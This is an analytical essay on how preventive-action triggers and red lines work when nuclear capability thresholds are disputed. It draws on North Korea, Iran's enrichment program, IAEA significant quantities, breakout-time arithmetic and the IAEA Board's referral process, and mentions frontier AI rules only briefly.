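# Triggers for preventive action when capability thresholds are disputed: nuclear and chemical cases, and what they offer for AI

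## What a trigger is and why the threshold is disputed

A trigger for preventive action is a rule or declared threat that ties a specified response to a finding that someone has reached a dangerous capability. The response may be an inspection, sanctions, sabotage, an air strike or a forced shutdown. Such triggers have long been part of efforts to control nuclear and chemical weapons, and lawmakers and companies now write comparable rules for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The capability is usually hard to observe and define, so governments with the same evidence can disagree about whether anyone has reached it.

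North Korea's nuclear program caused a disagreement of this sort that lasted more than a decade. In November 1993 American intelligence agencies put the chance that the country already had one or two nuclear weapons at "better than even", although it had never tested one. *When Does a State Become a “Nuclear Weapon State”?* (Hymans, 2010) traces this judgment to the analysts' belief that North Korea had accumulated a "significant quantity" of plutonium, the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) term for the amount from which it cannot rule out a bomb. By 2002 the CIA was telling Congress without qualification that North Korea had the weapons. In 2004 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, answered "What's the difference?" when pressed on whether North Korea had made weapons or only weapon-grade material.

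North Korea's first nuclear test, in October 2006, yielded between 0.2 and 1 kiloton. It was the weakest first test by any state, and experts have tended to doubt the success of any test below about 6 kilotons. Hymans concluded that the country was still not a nuclear weapon state at that date. It is also doubtful whether North Korea had removed any plutonium from its reactor before 1992, because documents it handed over in 2008 reportedly show that it had not. It did eventually acquire nuclear weapons, and Levite and Dalton (2026), in *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, count it among the states that sought them and succeeded.

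Hymans would keep the nuclear test as the main marker of a nuclear weapon state. A test is public, leaves little room for political spin, and matches the wording of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which refers to states that have "manufactured and exploded" a device. The obvious objection is Israel, which most experts believe has a large arsenal but which has apparently never tested a weapon. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter and his coauthors had argued the opposite of Hymans's position. If no substantial time need pass before a government can use nuclear weapons, they wrote, "in effect it has them". On that view, plutonium is what needs watching, because a state that has the material may build a bomb without warning.

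Each marker tends to produce a different error. A government that acted on the plutonium estimate in 1993 would have responded to a false alarm by attacking or punishing a country that apparently had no bomb. One that waits for a test may miss the crossing and learn of the bomb only once it exists.

### The parts of a trigger

To see how a trigger works, suppose four states announce what they will do if IAEA inspectors find more than 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in a fifth state. They will halt nuclear trade with that state at once, stop buying its oil if the uranium is still there after a month, and bomb its enrichment plant if the uranium is still there after three months.

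- The milestone is the capability that the four states really fear, a usable bomb. It appears nowhere in the rule.
- The proxy is the measurable thing that stands in for the milestone: here, 25 kilograms of uranium.
- The arbiter is the person or body whose finding counts as the decision that the trigger has gone off, in this case the inspectors.
- The escalation ladder is the order of the measures, together with the conditions for moving from one to the next.
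- The response is whatever the four states actually do at each step.

A sixth item, easy to forget, is a default rule for what happens when the arbiter cannot agree or does not act. Without a default, the rule as written has no effect if the fifth state locks the inspectors out, because there is no finding.

A red line is a simpler form of trigger. Guzansky (2013), in *Thin Red Lines*, describes it as a tripwire in which a state defines a prohibited act and the retaliation to expect. That state normally judges for itself whether the line has been crossed, and it may threaten force without setting out intermediate steps.

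Most of the argument is about which proxy to use for the threshold. Levite and Dalton divide the candidates into activities, such as a nuclear test or the preparation of a test site, and capabilities, of which a stock of fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that sustains a chain reaction) is the most common. They list five things that a state must develop to stand at the nuclear threshold: the material, a working warhead design, a means of delivery, armed forces able to handle the weapon, and a strategy for stopping short while keeping the option open. Analysts mostly measure the material because it is a bottleneck, it is the easiest of the five to quantify, and it is the only one that an international body has a mandate to monitor. These are good reasons to use it as a proxy, but it doesn't measure the other four.

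### Why states act early

Preventive action targets a capability that may become dangerous later, while pre-emptive action responds to an attack that a government believes is imminent. Levy, in *Preventive War*, distinguishes the two by motive. A state that pre-empts does not want war, but expects one immediately and wants the advantage of moving first. A state that acts preventively chooses to fight now because it fears fighting later on worse terms. Levy reserves the term "preventive war" for military force, although sabotage or an arms build-up can serve the same purpose.

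A state is tempted to act early when it expects to decline relative to its rival, because it expects to face larger demands later with less to bargain with. The rival may promise restraint today, but it is hard to hold a stronger state to a promise it made when it was weak. Levy argues that the incentive to act early grows with the size and permanence of the expected shift, and perhaps with its speed, since a fast shift leaves less time to arm or find allies. Small shifts can be enough if they carry the rival over an important military threshold. His clearest example is the nuclear threshold, for which he cites the Israeli strikes on an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian facility in 2007. The pattern predates nuclear weapons. Japan went to war with Russia in 1904 partly out of concern about what the completed trans-Siberian railway would let Russia do in East Asia.

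Bismarck, however, said that preventive war is "like suicide for fear of death", a remark Levy quotes. Such a war brings certain losses for a speculative benefit. If the target can rebuild within a few years, a strike may not delay it long enough to justify the risk. States often hold back. The United States, for example, did not use force to stop the Soviet Union or China from getting the bomb.

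Secrecy makes the problem worse. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, model a state that can invest in a sudden increase in its military power. If its rival can see the investment perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters it and peace prevails. If the investment can stay hidden, the state may be tempted to complete it before the rival can react. The rival, knowing this, may strike without conclusive evidence, and so may attack a state that was not investing at all. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* gives Iraq in 2003 as the example, and adds that Iran's insistence on peaceful purposes is weak evidence, since Iran would say the same if it wanted a bomb. A trigger therefore moves the two states towards the peaceful case if it rests on a proxy that both can observe, but not if only the suspected state can observe it.

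### Four weaknesses of a red line

*Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (Altman, 2015) argues that a rival facing a red line looks for ways to gain as much as possible without clearly crossing it. This is easier when the line is arbitrary, imprecise, unverifiable or incomplete, and many lines have more than one of these weaknesses.

A threshold is arbitrary when the levels just above and below it are nearly the same. One example is a ceiling on uranium enrichment, the process that raises the share of the isotope uranium-235. Levite and Dalton note that enrichment above 20 percent has few legitimate peaceful uses, so 20 is a reasonable ceiling. But 21 percent is hardly more dangerous than 20, and a government that has threatened war over the ceiling will find it hard to start one over a single percentage point. The rival can then go to 22, and keep going in small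 steps because no single step justifies the response. A nuclear explosion is clearly different from anything short of it, which is much of the reason Hymans prefers it as a marker.

Imprecision comes from how a threshold is worded. In 2021 Robert Malley, the US envoy for Iran, said that his government would not "sit idly by" if Iran's nuclear advances got "too close for comfort". Brewer and Miller (2021) quote the remark in *A Redline for Iran?*, where they ask which advances Washington would actually use force to prevent. A vague line lets the government that draws it choose when to act, but it also lets the rival act on the most permissive reading.

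A line is unverifiable if the state that drew it cannot tell when someone has crossed it. A ban on weaponization, the work of turning fissile material into a working warhead, is unverifiable in this sense. Brewer and Miller point out that international inspectors do not track such work in Iran, and that it would be much harder for outsiders to detect and stop than enrichment.

An incomplete line blocks one route to the milestone but leaves another open. A rival can then design around the line, complying with its terms while reaching the milestone another way. In 1977 the Soviet Union and the United States discovered that South Africa was preparing a nuclear test site in the Kalahari desert, and both pressed it not to conduct a test. South Africa went on to build a handful of nuclear weapons in secret, as Levite and Dalton recount.

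Besides small steps and designing around, a rival can use the fait accompli. *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence* (Altman 2018) explains it with an armed criminal who meets a wealthy man holding a wallet. The criminal can shoot the man and take the wallet, which is brute force. He can threaten to shoot unless the man hands it over, which is coercion. Or he can grab the wallet and bet that the man will not attack him to get it back, which is the fait accompli. This last option needs no credible threat at the moment of taking.

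Altman's evidence is about territory. In his 2015 data, two-thirds of all land grabs since 1918 targeted a gray area, such as an ambiguous border or an island between two countries. His 2018 count has 36 seizures of islands since 1918, of which only one, in the Falklands, provoked a war. It is uncertain how far this applies to weapons. In one respect the tactic probably works better for them, because the victim of a land grab can try to take the land back, whereas a state that reveals a finished bomb has the means to deter anyone from removing it.

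### Two tests for acting

A government that suspects a crossing has to decide with incomplete evidence, and a little arithmetic shows what the decision depends on. Let *p* be the probability that the rival really is crossing the line. Let *F* be the cost of a false alarm and *L* the cost of a missed crossing. If the government acts, it risks a false alarm, at an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*. If it waits, it risks a missed crossing, at an expected cost of *p* × *L*. Acting is the cheaper course when

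*p* > *F* / (*F* + *L*).

Two governments could read the same intelligence, agree that *p* is 20 percent, and disagree only about how bad a missed crossing would be.

| | *L* compared with *F* | Probability needed to act | Expected cost of acting | Expected cost of waiting | Decision at 20% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government A | nine times as large | 10% | 0.8*F* | 1.8*F* | act |
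| Government B | equal | 50% | 0.8*F* | 0.2*F* | wait |

Neither has made a mistake. They will keep disagreeing, however good the evidence is, unless more intelligence moves the probability below 10 percent or above 50.

The formula makes action look better than it is in two ways. First, it assumes that action always works. If a strike has only a 40 percent chance of stopping the program, it averts only 40 percent of *L* on average, and Government A's threshold rises from 10 percent to about 22, so it too should wait. Second, the formula leaves out the harm that can follow from justified action, and a rival that really is building a bomb may well retaliate. The formula also cannot correct a bad estimate. The 1993 judgment on North Korea, "better than even", is above both governments' thresholds.

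The other test concerns time. Lead time is the interval between the moment a rival meets the proxy and the moment it reaches the milestone, and a trigger can prevent something only if

lead time > time to detect + time to decide + time to act.

Suppose that detection takes three weeks, the decision four, and the response two, for a total of nine weeks. In late 2021 Brewer and Miller thought that Iran could probably make enough enriched uranium for a bomb in about a month, but would need another year or two to produce a weapon that a missile could deliver. The trigger fails if the milestone is the uranium, because nine weeks is too long. Nine weeks seems short enough if the milestone is the deliverable weapon, but detection may then take more than three weeks because inspectors do not track the remaining work. Similarly, Levite and Dalton regard "breakout time", the usual estimate of how long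 a state needs to produce material for one bomb, as at best a partial guide to how long other states would have to respond.

Wohlstetter's argument applies this test with a lead time close to zero. If he was right that material can become a weapon almost at once, a trigger tied to the material comes too late, and the proxy has to be the plants that produce it, as some of his successors want.

But moving the proxy earlier makes the first test harder to pass. Japan has been able to separate plutonium since the 1970s and could probably build a weapon within months, yet Levite and Dalton find little public evidence that it has active plans to. An early proxy flags countries like Japan as well as those that intend to build a bomb, so any one alarm is less likely to be real. I know of no proxy in the nuclear record that avoids this trade-off entirely.

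### Disputes over facts, definitions and risk

Governments that argue about whether a rival has crossed a threshold may be arguing about different things. Some disputes are about facts, such as how much plutonium left a reactor or whether a tunnel in the desert is a test shaft. The remedy for these is access to sites and records. The roughly 18,000 pages that North Korea handed over did more to answer the plutonium question than fifteen years of outside estimates.

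Access does not resolve a dispute over definitions. Levite and Dalton report that nuclear analysts have no clear agreement on how to define or measure the threshold. They propose defining it as the ability to acquire at least one explosive device within roughly three to six months of deciding to do so. They also expect well-informed experts acting in good faith to use different measures and reach different answers. Hymans and Gratias trace the difference between President Obama's red line on Iran (no weapon) and Prime Minister Netanyahu's (no weapons capability) to the question of whether a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium is equivalent to a bomb. Two governments could agree on exactly how much uranium a country has and still disagree on whether it has crossed the threshold. It helps to agree on a written proxy before a case arises, when neither side yet knows whom the wording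 will favor.

The hardest disputes are about acceptable risk, but they are often mistaken for technical ones. Lebovic (2016), in *Red Lines and Green Lights*, finds this throughout the American debates on Soviet nuclear forces. Hawks and doves argued over missile numbers, payloads and treaty loopholes, but their underlying disagreement was about Soviet goals and the costs and risks that Moscow would accept. The argument faded after the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections and agreed to cut its land-based missiles, in treaties of 1987 and 1991. By Lebovic's account, the hawks had by then changed their minds about the purpose of the Soviet force, although its structure had not changed significantly. He thinks the debate over Iran has repeated the mistake of treating a disagreement about goals and risk as a technical one.

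Lebovic's case is partly about risk and partly about a kind of fact, Soviet intentions, which no inspector could have measured. Governments A and B already agree on the probability, so their dispute is more purely about risk. They can agree in advance on whose judgment will count, or they can choose a less harmful first response. If a needless inspection would do a fifth as much harm as a needless strike, and an inspection would stop a real crossing just as well, Government B's threshold falls from 50 percent to about 17 percent, and at a probability of 20 percent both governments want to send the inspectors.

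## Counting nuclear material: the significant quantity and breakout time

Inspectors can check whether all of a country's nuclear material is where it should be, but they cannot measure its leaders' intentions, which partly determine whether it has a bomb program. Cochran and Paine (1995), in *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed*, quote the official aim of inspections in NPT members without nuclear weapons: "the timely detection of the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" to weapons "or for purposes unknown". Because the aim covers unknown purposes, an inspector who finds plutonium missing does not have to show why anyone took it.

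The IAEA checks each state's declaration of its nuclear material by counting items, taking samples and comparing records. It also looks for undeclared material. To plan this work, its staff map the routes by which a state could acquire enough material for a weapon. According to the IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary, they do this without judging whether the state intends to follow any of those routes.

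### How much, and how soon

The IAEA uses a unit called the significant quantity to judge whether a discrepancy in nuclear material is large enough to matter. One significant quantity is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium enriched to 20 percent or more). For uranium below 20 percent, which would need further enrichment before it could be used in a bomb, it is 75 kilograms of uranium-235. The uranium figures count only the uranium-235, so 25 kilograms is the amount in about 28 kilograms of uranium at 90 percent enrichment, which is weapons grade, or in 125 kilograms at 20 percent.

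The IAEA also has to decide how often to inspect. It estimates how long a state would need to turn each type of material into the metal parts of a bomb, and its 2001 glossary sets goals for how quickly to detect a diversion, which roughly match those times.

| Material | Time to make metal bomb parts | Goal for detecting a diversion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | one month |
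| The same, as oxides or other compounds | 1–3 weeks | one month |
| The same, inside irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | three months |
| Uranium below 20 percent | 3–12 months | one year |

These estimates assume that the state lacks only the nuclear material. It already has the plants it needs, has practiced with dummy materials, and has built and tested all the non-nuclear parts of the device. Inspectors can therefore leave bomb design out of their calculations. Even so, the one-month goal is loose, because a state that took highly enriched metal just after an inspection could finish the nuclear parts about three weeks before the next one.

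At each plant, inspectors check that nobody has removed a significant quantity, either all at once or in small amounts over an accounting period. Their measurements are never exact, so they must choose how much error to accept. In 2001 the IAEA set its sampling plans to give either a 90 percent or a 20 percent chance of detecting a diversion, depending on how much assurance it wanted, and it usually limited the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent.

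A 5 percent false-alarm rate can still make most alarms false, because honest plants greatly outnumber dishonest ones. Suppose that one plant in 200 is diverting material and that inspectors test each plant once, at the 90 percent level. Among 200 plants, they should expect about ten false alarms and one real one. Any single alarm then has about an 8 percent chance of being real, which is too low even for Government A in the earlier example, which would act at 10 percent. So it makes sense that a discrepancy of a significant quantity or more leads first to an investigation. The IAEA treats it as a possible "anomaly", a condition that might result from diversion. Refusing to let inspectors in is also an anomaly, so the IAEA can still report a state that denies access.

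### Is eight kilograms too much?

Cochran and Paine, of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued that the significant quantities were "technically indefensible". The Nagasaki bomb used 6.1 kilograms of plutonium and yielded 20 kilotons. Cochran and Paine estimated that the same 1945 design with only 3 kilograms would still yield about 1 kiloton, and that a highly capable designer could get that yield from 1 kilogram of plutonium or 2.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. They wanted the IAEA to cut its figures about eightfold, to 1 kilogram of plutonium and 3 kilograms of uranium-235. American regulators already applied their strictest security rules starting at 2 kilograms of plutonium.

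Cochran and Paine described a plant that makes plutonium fuel. About 15 kilograms of plutonium gets stuck in its equipment each year, and the operators can measure this residue only to within 10 percent, so the uncertainty grows by 1.5 kilograms a year. It passes 1 kilogram in the first year but takes about five years to approach 8 kilograms, the existing figure at which the IAEA would become seriously concerned. Under that figure, someone could remove what Cochran and Paine count as several bombs' worth of plutonium without the loss standing out from the measurement error.

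The IAEA barely disputed the physics. Its spokesman, David Kyd, told the *Wall Street Journal* in 1994 that the agency had known for some time that its estimates were too high. But he said that its member states set the benchmarks, and that the $68 million it spent annually on inspections could easily double if it had to account for smaller losses. The head of its safeguards department replied to Cochran and Paine that repeated reviews, which considered cost and the availability of weapons technology, had not justified a change. He added that inspections have some chance of detecting a diversion of any size, so a diversion of 7 kilograms could be caught even though it is below the 8-kilogram benchmark. Carson Mark, a former head of bomb design at Los Alamos, objected for a different reason. He doubted that terrorist groups could match what sophisticated designers do with small amounts, and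 thought that announcing a lower standard would be a mistake.

Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, gives the fullest version of the agency's defense, which is that the significant quantity is a planning unit and that people who describe it as the minimum needed for a bomb have misunderstood it. The IAEA uses it to decide how often to inspect a plant, so that nobody can remove that much material between visits. If the plutonium figure fell from 8 kilograms to 4, inspections would have to be about twice as frequent, and the agency is chronically short of money. Moore accepts that the system arguably has a gap if a state can divert enough material for a weapon without detection.

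This defense is reasonable when the number is used to schedule inspections, but weaker when governments use it to judge how close a country is to a bomb, as they did with Iran in 2012. Israeli officials were reportedly worried that Iran would soon have a bomb's worth of uranium enriched to 20 percent. *Where Is Israel's Red Line for Iran?* (2012), an anonymous post on Arms Control Wonk, calculated how much Iran had. It had 91.4 kilograms in storage as uranium hexafluoride, the gas that enrichment plants use. About 62 kilograms of that was uranium, and about 12 kilograms was uranium-235, or perhaps 11 after the losses of further enrichment. Adding material that Iran had begun turning into reactor fuel but could still recover brought the total to about 20 kilograms.

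Twenty kilograms is less than the IAEA's 25, but both it and the 11 kilograms in storage exceed the 4 to 9 kilograms that Cochran and Paine thought a moderately capable program would need. Iran had therefore passed their threshold but not the IAEA's. More inspections would not have settled which threshold to use, because nobody disputed the inspectors' figures.

### Working back from one year

Breakout time depends on how many centrifuges a state has as well as how much uranium, so unlike a count of material, it reflects how fast the state could produce more.

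The 2015 deal between Iran and six world powers, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, started from a target for breakout time. Nephew (2019), who had helped the negotiators, explains in *The New Red Line on Iran Will Fail* that they wanted at least a year to organize a response if Iran abandoned its obligations and raced for a weapon. They judged a year reasonable, though not necessarily the minimum. Before the deal, Iran's breakout time was only a few months.

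The terms of the deal follow from the arithmetic of enrichment. Engineers measure the effort in separative work units. To make *P* kilograms of product from *F* kilograms of feed, leaving *W* kilograms of waste, a plant must do

work = *P* × V(*p*) + *W* × V(*w*) − *F* × V(*f*), where V(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) × ln(*x* / (1 − *x*))

and *p*, *w* and *f* are the shares of uranium-235 in the product, waste and feed. The deal allowed Iran to enrich uranium with 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type. The table applies the formula to that number of machines, with one significant quantity at 90 percent enrichment as the product. It assumes that each machine does 0.85 units of work a year. The waste is at 0.4 percent in the first row, and in each later row it matches the starting material of the row above.

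| Starting material | Uranium needed | Work needed (units) | Time with 5,060 centrifuges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural uranium (0.7%) | 8,000 kg | 4,700 | 13 months |
| Enriched to 3.67% | 840 kg | 1,460 | 4 months |
| Enriched to 20% | 150 kg | 290 | 3–4 weeks |
| Enriched to 60% | 49 kg | 62 | 5 days |

Most of the work of enriching uranium comes in the early stages. A state that has enriched uranium to 60 percent has already done nearly 99 percent of the work needed to bring it to 90 percent.

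The deal therefore needed three limits. The cap on centrifuges limited the rate of enrichment work, but a large enough stock of enriched uranium would still have cut the time to four months. The deal also capped the stockpile at 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, which contains about 203 kilograms of uranium, or roughly a quarter of the 840 kilograms needed in the second row. It capped enrichment at 3.67 percent because even a modest stock at 20 percent would have cut the time to weeks. By the formula, Iran would have needed about 11 months if it had used up its permitted stock and then switched to natural uranium, which is close to the target. The cap on centrifuges was to last ten years, and the limits on stockpile and enrichment level fifteen.

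Real estimates also depend on how well the centrifuges run, how long it takes to rearrange them, and whether the state brings back machines it had taken out of service. Nephew objected for this reason when the Trump administration began in 2019 to treat any shortening of the one-year figure as a red line. For the threat to work, Iran had to be able to tell when it was about to cross the line, and it was unlikely to calculate breakout time the same way Washington did.

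The caps do not have this problem, because both Iran and the inspectors could weigh Iran's stock and know whether it was above 300 kilograms. The inspectors' findings would matter in any complaint under the deal's dispute procedure. A one-year breakout time was a sensible target for designing the limits, but the limits make a much better trigger. The American position in October 2026 had neither a target nor a limit. *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Vice President Vance demanded a "meaningful" reduction in Iran's enrichment capacity, and that it was not clear exactly what he meant.

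A year also seems long enough to pass the lead-time test. Nephew thought the IAEA would spot and report a dash at Iran's known plants within days, which would leave most of the year for deciding and acting. He thought a dash unlikely because Iran knew that others would detect and stop it, and he considered a "sneakout" at secret plants a more plausible route to a bomb. Breakout time is of little use for assessing that route, because the number of centrifuges at a secret plant is unknown.

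### Ten bombs' worth of uranium

Iran later enriched well beyond the deal's limits. According to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), the IAEA puts its stock at 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent. The usual conversion into bombs takes two steps:

440.9 kg × 0.60 = 264.5 kg of uranium-235

264.5 kg ÷ 25 kg = 10.6 significant quantities

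This matches the public statements. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said the stock could allow Iran to build as many as 10 bombs if it decided to. In The Jerusalem Post's *Iran has several tons of nuclear material outside IAEA's scope*, the head of Israel's atomic energy commission calls the stock "equivalent to more than 10 nuclear devices".

The precision is misleading because the number of bombs depends on assumptions about enrichment plants and bomb designers. Some uranium-235 ends up in the waste when a plant enriches from 60 to 90 percent, and at the 49 kilograms per bomb in the table above, the stock is enough for nine bombs. With Cochran and Paine's proposed unit of 3 kilograms, the same stock would be enough for 88.

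The estimate of 440.9 kilograms is also old. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) dates it to June 13, 2025, the day Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites. Inspectors should normally verify such material every month, but by November 2026 they had been unable to do so for 17 months. Without access, they cannot update the estimate. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) adds that the agency did not know the exact location of a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan, or whether it held any nuclear material.

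Even a perfect count of nuclear material would show only how many bombs a state could make. Grossi added that the stock does not mean that Iran has a weapon. The count would be the same whether or not Iran had a finished warhead design, and whether or not its leaders had decided to build a bomb. Japan has separated thousands of significant quantities of fissile material from spent fuel and remains quite securely a state without nuclear weapons, according to *Iran and the Nuclear Threshold* (Hymans and Gratias, 2013). A trigger based on the count alone would have applied to Japan long before it applied to Iran.

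### What a threshold state needs besides material

Levite and Dalton try to define the threshold in a way that distinguishes Japan from Iran. They count a country as a threshold state only if it is three to six months from a first bomb and put itself there on purpose. A state with "latency" has capabilities that came with a peaceful program, has no plan for a weapon, and would need more than two years to build one. A "hedging" state has deliberately created the option to build a weapon but is still more than six months away. States that have made the cores and components of a weapon and only need to assemble them are past the threshold, as India and Pakistan apparently were in the 1990s.

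A state can advance at different speeds on Levite and Dalton's five requirements: material, warhead, delivery, armed forces and strategy. They warn that measuring only the material can give "very misleading assessments". The error can go either way. A state with plenty of near-weapons-grade uranium but no warhead small enough for a missile could have a crude device within months, but its breakout time would make a usable arsenal seem closer than it was. A state that had finished its warhead and missiles but was still short of uranium would have a reassuringly long breakout time, yet it could have a deliverable weapon soon after the uranium arrived.

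Ali Akbar Salehi, a former head of Iran's atomic energy organization, compared the country's nuclear program to a car in 2024. He said that a car needs a chassis, an engine and a gearbox, and that Iran had made the engine and the gearbox. The US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, considered only the material when he said that enriching uranium to 60 percent makes a country "in essence" a threshold state. Levite and Dalton quote both men, and their own definition of a threshold state is closer to Salehi's description. However, outsiders cannot easily check that description.

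Better intelligence may help less than one would hope. Iraqi scientists promised Saddam Hussein technically infeasible progress toward a bomb, so a spy who read their reports could have overestimated the program. Foreign experts usually come from countries that built their weapons decades ago, and they may expect others to be as cautious as their own programs were. The five-part definition describes what governments fear better than a weight of uranium does, but it is much harder to use as a trigger because two of its parts are largely matters of planning and intent, and international inspectors cover only the material.

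### A test as the marker

Hymans and Gratias would avoid most of this guesswork by keeping the nuclear test as the marker, as Hymans had proposed in 2010. They note that American intelligence agencies have a poor record of judging whether a secretive state has a significant quantity. The test standard also makes bluffing harder. By their account, North Korea bluffed two American administrations that were focused on its plutonium, until its weak test in 2006 exposed the bluff.

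Hymans and Gratias's main evidence is historical. Of the ten states they count as having acquired nuclear weapons, only Israel almost certainly put them into service without testing first. Other scholars often say the same of South Africa and Pakistan. Hymans and Gratias reply that South Africa probably carried out a secret test in 1979. They also cite Pakistan's former president, Pervez Musharraf, who said that his country had no operational weapons until about a year after its 1998 tests. The global network of sensors built to police the nuclear test ban has since made it almost impossible to test in secret.

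They also doubt that Iran would follow Israel's example. Israel had access to data from French tests, an American government willing to keep quiet, no regional nuclear rival, and institutions that could keep a secret. Iran had none of these, and it had consistently tested its missiles before putting them into service. They argue carefully, but they are predicting one government's behavior from a handful of cases, and they admit that they cannot rule out an untested Iranian arsenal.

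Critics of the test standard have a simpler objection, which is that it triggers action too late. They regard the accumulation of a bomb's worth of material as the last stage that outsiders can reliably track. Robert Gates, a former US defense secretary, asked how anyone could tell that a state at the threshold had not assembled a weapon. Israeli officials wanted to act even earlier. In 2012 they indicated that their red line was 240 kilograms of uranium enriched to 20 percent, which would leave Iran one or two months from a significant quantity of weapons-grade uranium.

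The critics are right for the purpose of prevention, even if a test is the better evidence that a state has the bomb. The cases Hymans and Gratias cite suggest that the lead time after a test is not quite zero, since India needed several more months of engineering after its 1998 tests before it was confident in its weapons. But few governments would want to attack during those months, when the target has just shown that it can set off a nuclear explosion.

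A possible compromise is to watch for test preparations, though they are an unreliable guide to how close a state is to a weapon. Gates and others expected American intelligence to notice full-scale preparations for an Iranian test, which would give some warning before the explosion. But South Africa was preparing its Kalahari test site before it had produced any highly enriched uranium, according to Levite and Dalton. Brazil prepared two shafts for nuclear tests but never carried out a test or acquired a weapon.

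## Who declares a breach: the IAEA Board, the Security Council and the Iran snapback

Inspectors can report that uranium is missing, but they have no power to declare that a state has broken its obligations, or to punish it. The first decision belongs to the IAEA's Board of Governors, on which 35 member governments sit. UN sanctions need a further decision, by the Security Council. A case that goes the whole way climbs six steps:

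1. Inspectors make routine visits to declared sites and compare what they find with the state's records.
2. If something does not match, the IAEA asks the state to explain.
3. If the answer is not good enough, the IAEA can ask for a special inspection, which may cover places that the state never declared.
4. The IAEA's Director General reports the facts to the Board.
5. The Board votes on whether the facts amount to non-compliance with the state's safeguards agreement, the treaty under which it accepts inspections.
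6. The Board reports the non-compliance to the Security Council.

The IAEA's staff carry out the first four steps, and governments vote on the last two. Article XII.C of the IAEA's founding Statute covers both votes. If the Board finds non-compliance, it must call on the state to correct it and "shall report" it to all IAEA members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. The article sets no deadline for the report. The Board decides by a simple majority of those voting for or against, so no country has a veto.

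Dividing the work this way makes sense because inspectors are well placed to establish that a sample contains undeclared uranium, while the governments that would have to act on the finding want to judge for themselves whether it reflects sloppy record-keeping or is a matter for the Security Council. The drawback is that governments reading the same report vote differently, partly according to their alliances. Russia and China voted to report Iran to the Security Council in 2006 and voted against doing so in 2026.

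Under Article 19 of Iran's safeguards agreement, which follows the standard text for NPT members without nuclear weapons, the Board can report a state if the IAEA cannot verify that no nuclear material has been diverted. The Board does not have to prove diversion, so a state cannot halt the process by locking inspectors out. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) reproduces the June 2026 resolution in which the Board cited this article.

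### Refused access: North Korea in 1993

The Board used this power against North Korea in 1993. North Korea had told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. Samples that inspectors took in 1992 suggested it had done so several times, and American satellite photographs showed two sites that looked like storage sites for the resulting waste. In February 1993 Hans Blix, then Director General, asked for a special inspection of both sites. North Korea refused, saying the sites were military, and in March it announced it was leaving the NPT. On April 1, about seven weeks after Blix's request, the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council in the same resolution.

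North Korea's refusal to allow access was enough to declare a breach, so nobody had to settle how much plutonium it had, which was still in doubt fifteen years later. As a proxy, refused access is hard to dispute and easy for any government to observe, though it is weak evidence of how close a state is to a bomb.

In May 1993 the Security Council called on North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal but imposed no sanctions. When the Board reported Syria in 2011 over a suspected reactor that Israel had bombed, the Council took no action. The IAEA has also been wary of special inspections since 1993, perhaps because a formal request turns a technical question into a public ultimatum. The Board reached its finding against Iran in June 2025 without a special inspection.

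### Fifteen months from finding to referral

On June 12, 2025, the IAEA Board found that Iran's failures to cooperate since 2019 amounted to non-compliance, but it did not report this to the Security Council until September 9, 2026. The finding concerned old evidence. Inspectors had detected traces of uranium at sites that Iran had never declared, and the IAEA had spent years asking for an explanation. Western officials suspect that the traces could be evidence of a secret weapons program that lasted until 2003, according to *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

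| Date | Board decision on Iran | For | Against | Abstained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2025 | Finds Iran in non-compliance | 19 | 3 | 11 |
| November 2025 | Demands information on enriched uranium and bombed sites | 19 | 3 | 12 |
| June 2026 | Restates the finding and leaves the timing of the report open | 21 | 3 | 10 |
| September 2026 | Reports Iran to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 |

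The rows add up to less than 35 because one or two members did not vote each time. In September 2026 the member that did not vote was a country in arrears, diplomats told the Associated Press. Russia, China and Niger voted against. Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, pointed out that about a third of the Board had opposed the referral or withheld support, according to IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026). His arithmetic was right, but under the Board's rules only the 23 votes in favour and the three against counted.

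France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, which proposed the referral, argued in a joint statement that the report was a "mandatory obligation" under the Statute (UK government, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran*, 2026). The statement also lists the five meetings at which the Board had put off the report, in June, September and November 2025 and in March and June 2026. Since the Board could postpone the report five times, reporting was in practice optional. In 1993 the Board had gone from finding to referral in a day, and with Iran in 2005 and 2006 it had taken a little over four months.

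The case for waiting was that Iran might cooperate to avoid a referral, and that a threat loses its force once carried out. Waiting may also have won votes, since the majority grew from 19 to 23. But the four governments conceded that waiting had not improved Iran's behavior. In the three months before the referral, Iran gave inspectors no access to any nuclear facility.

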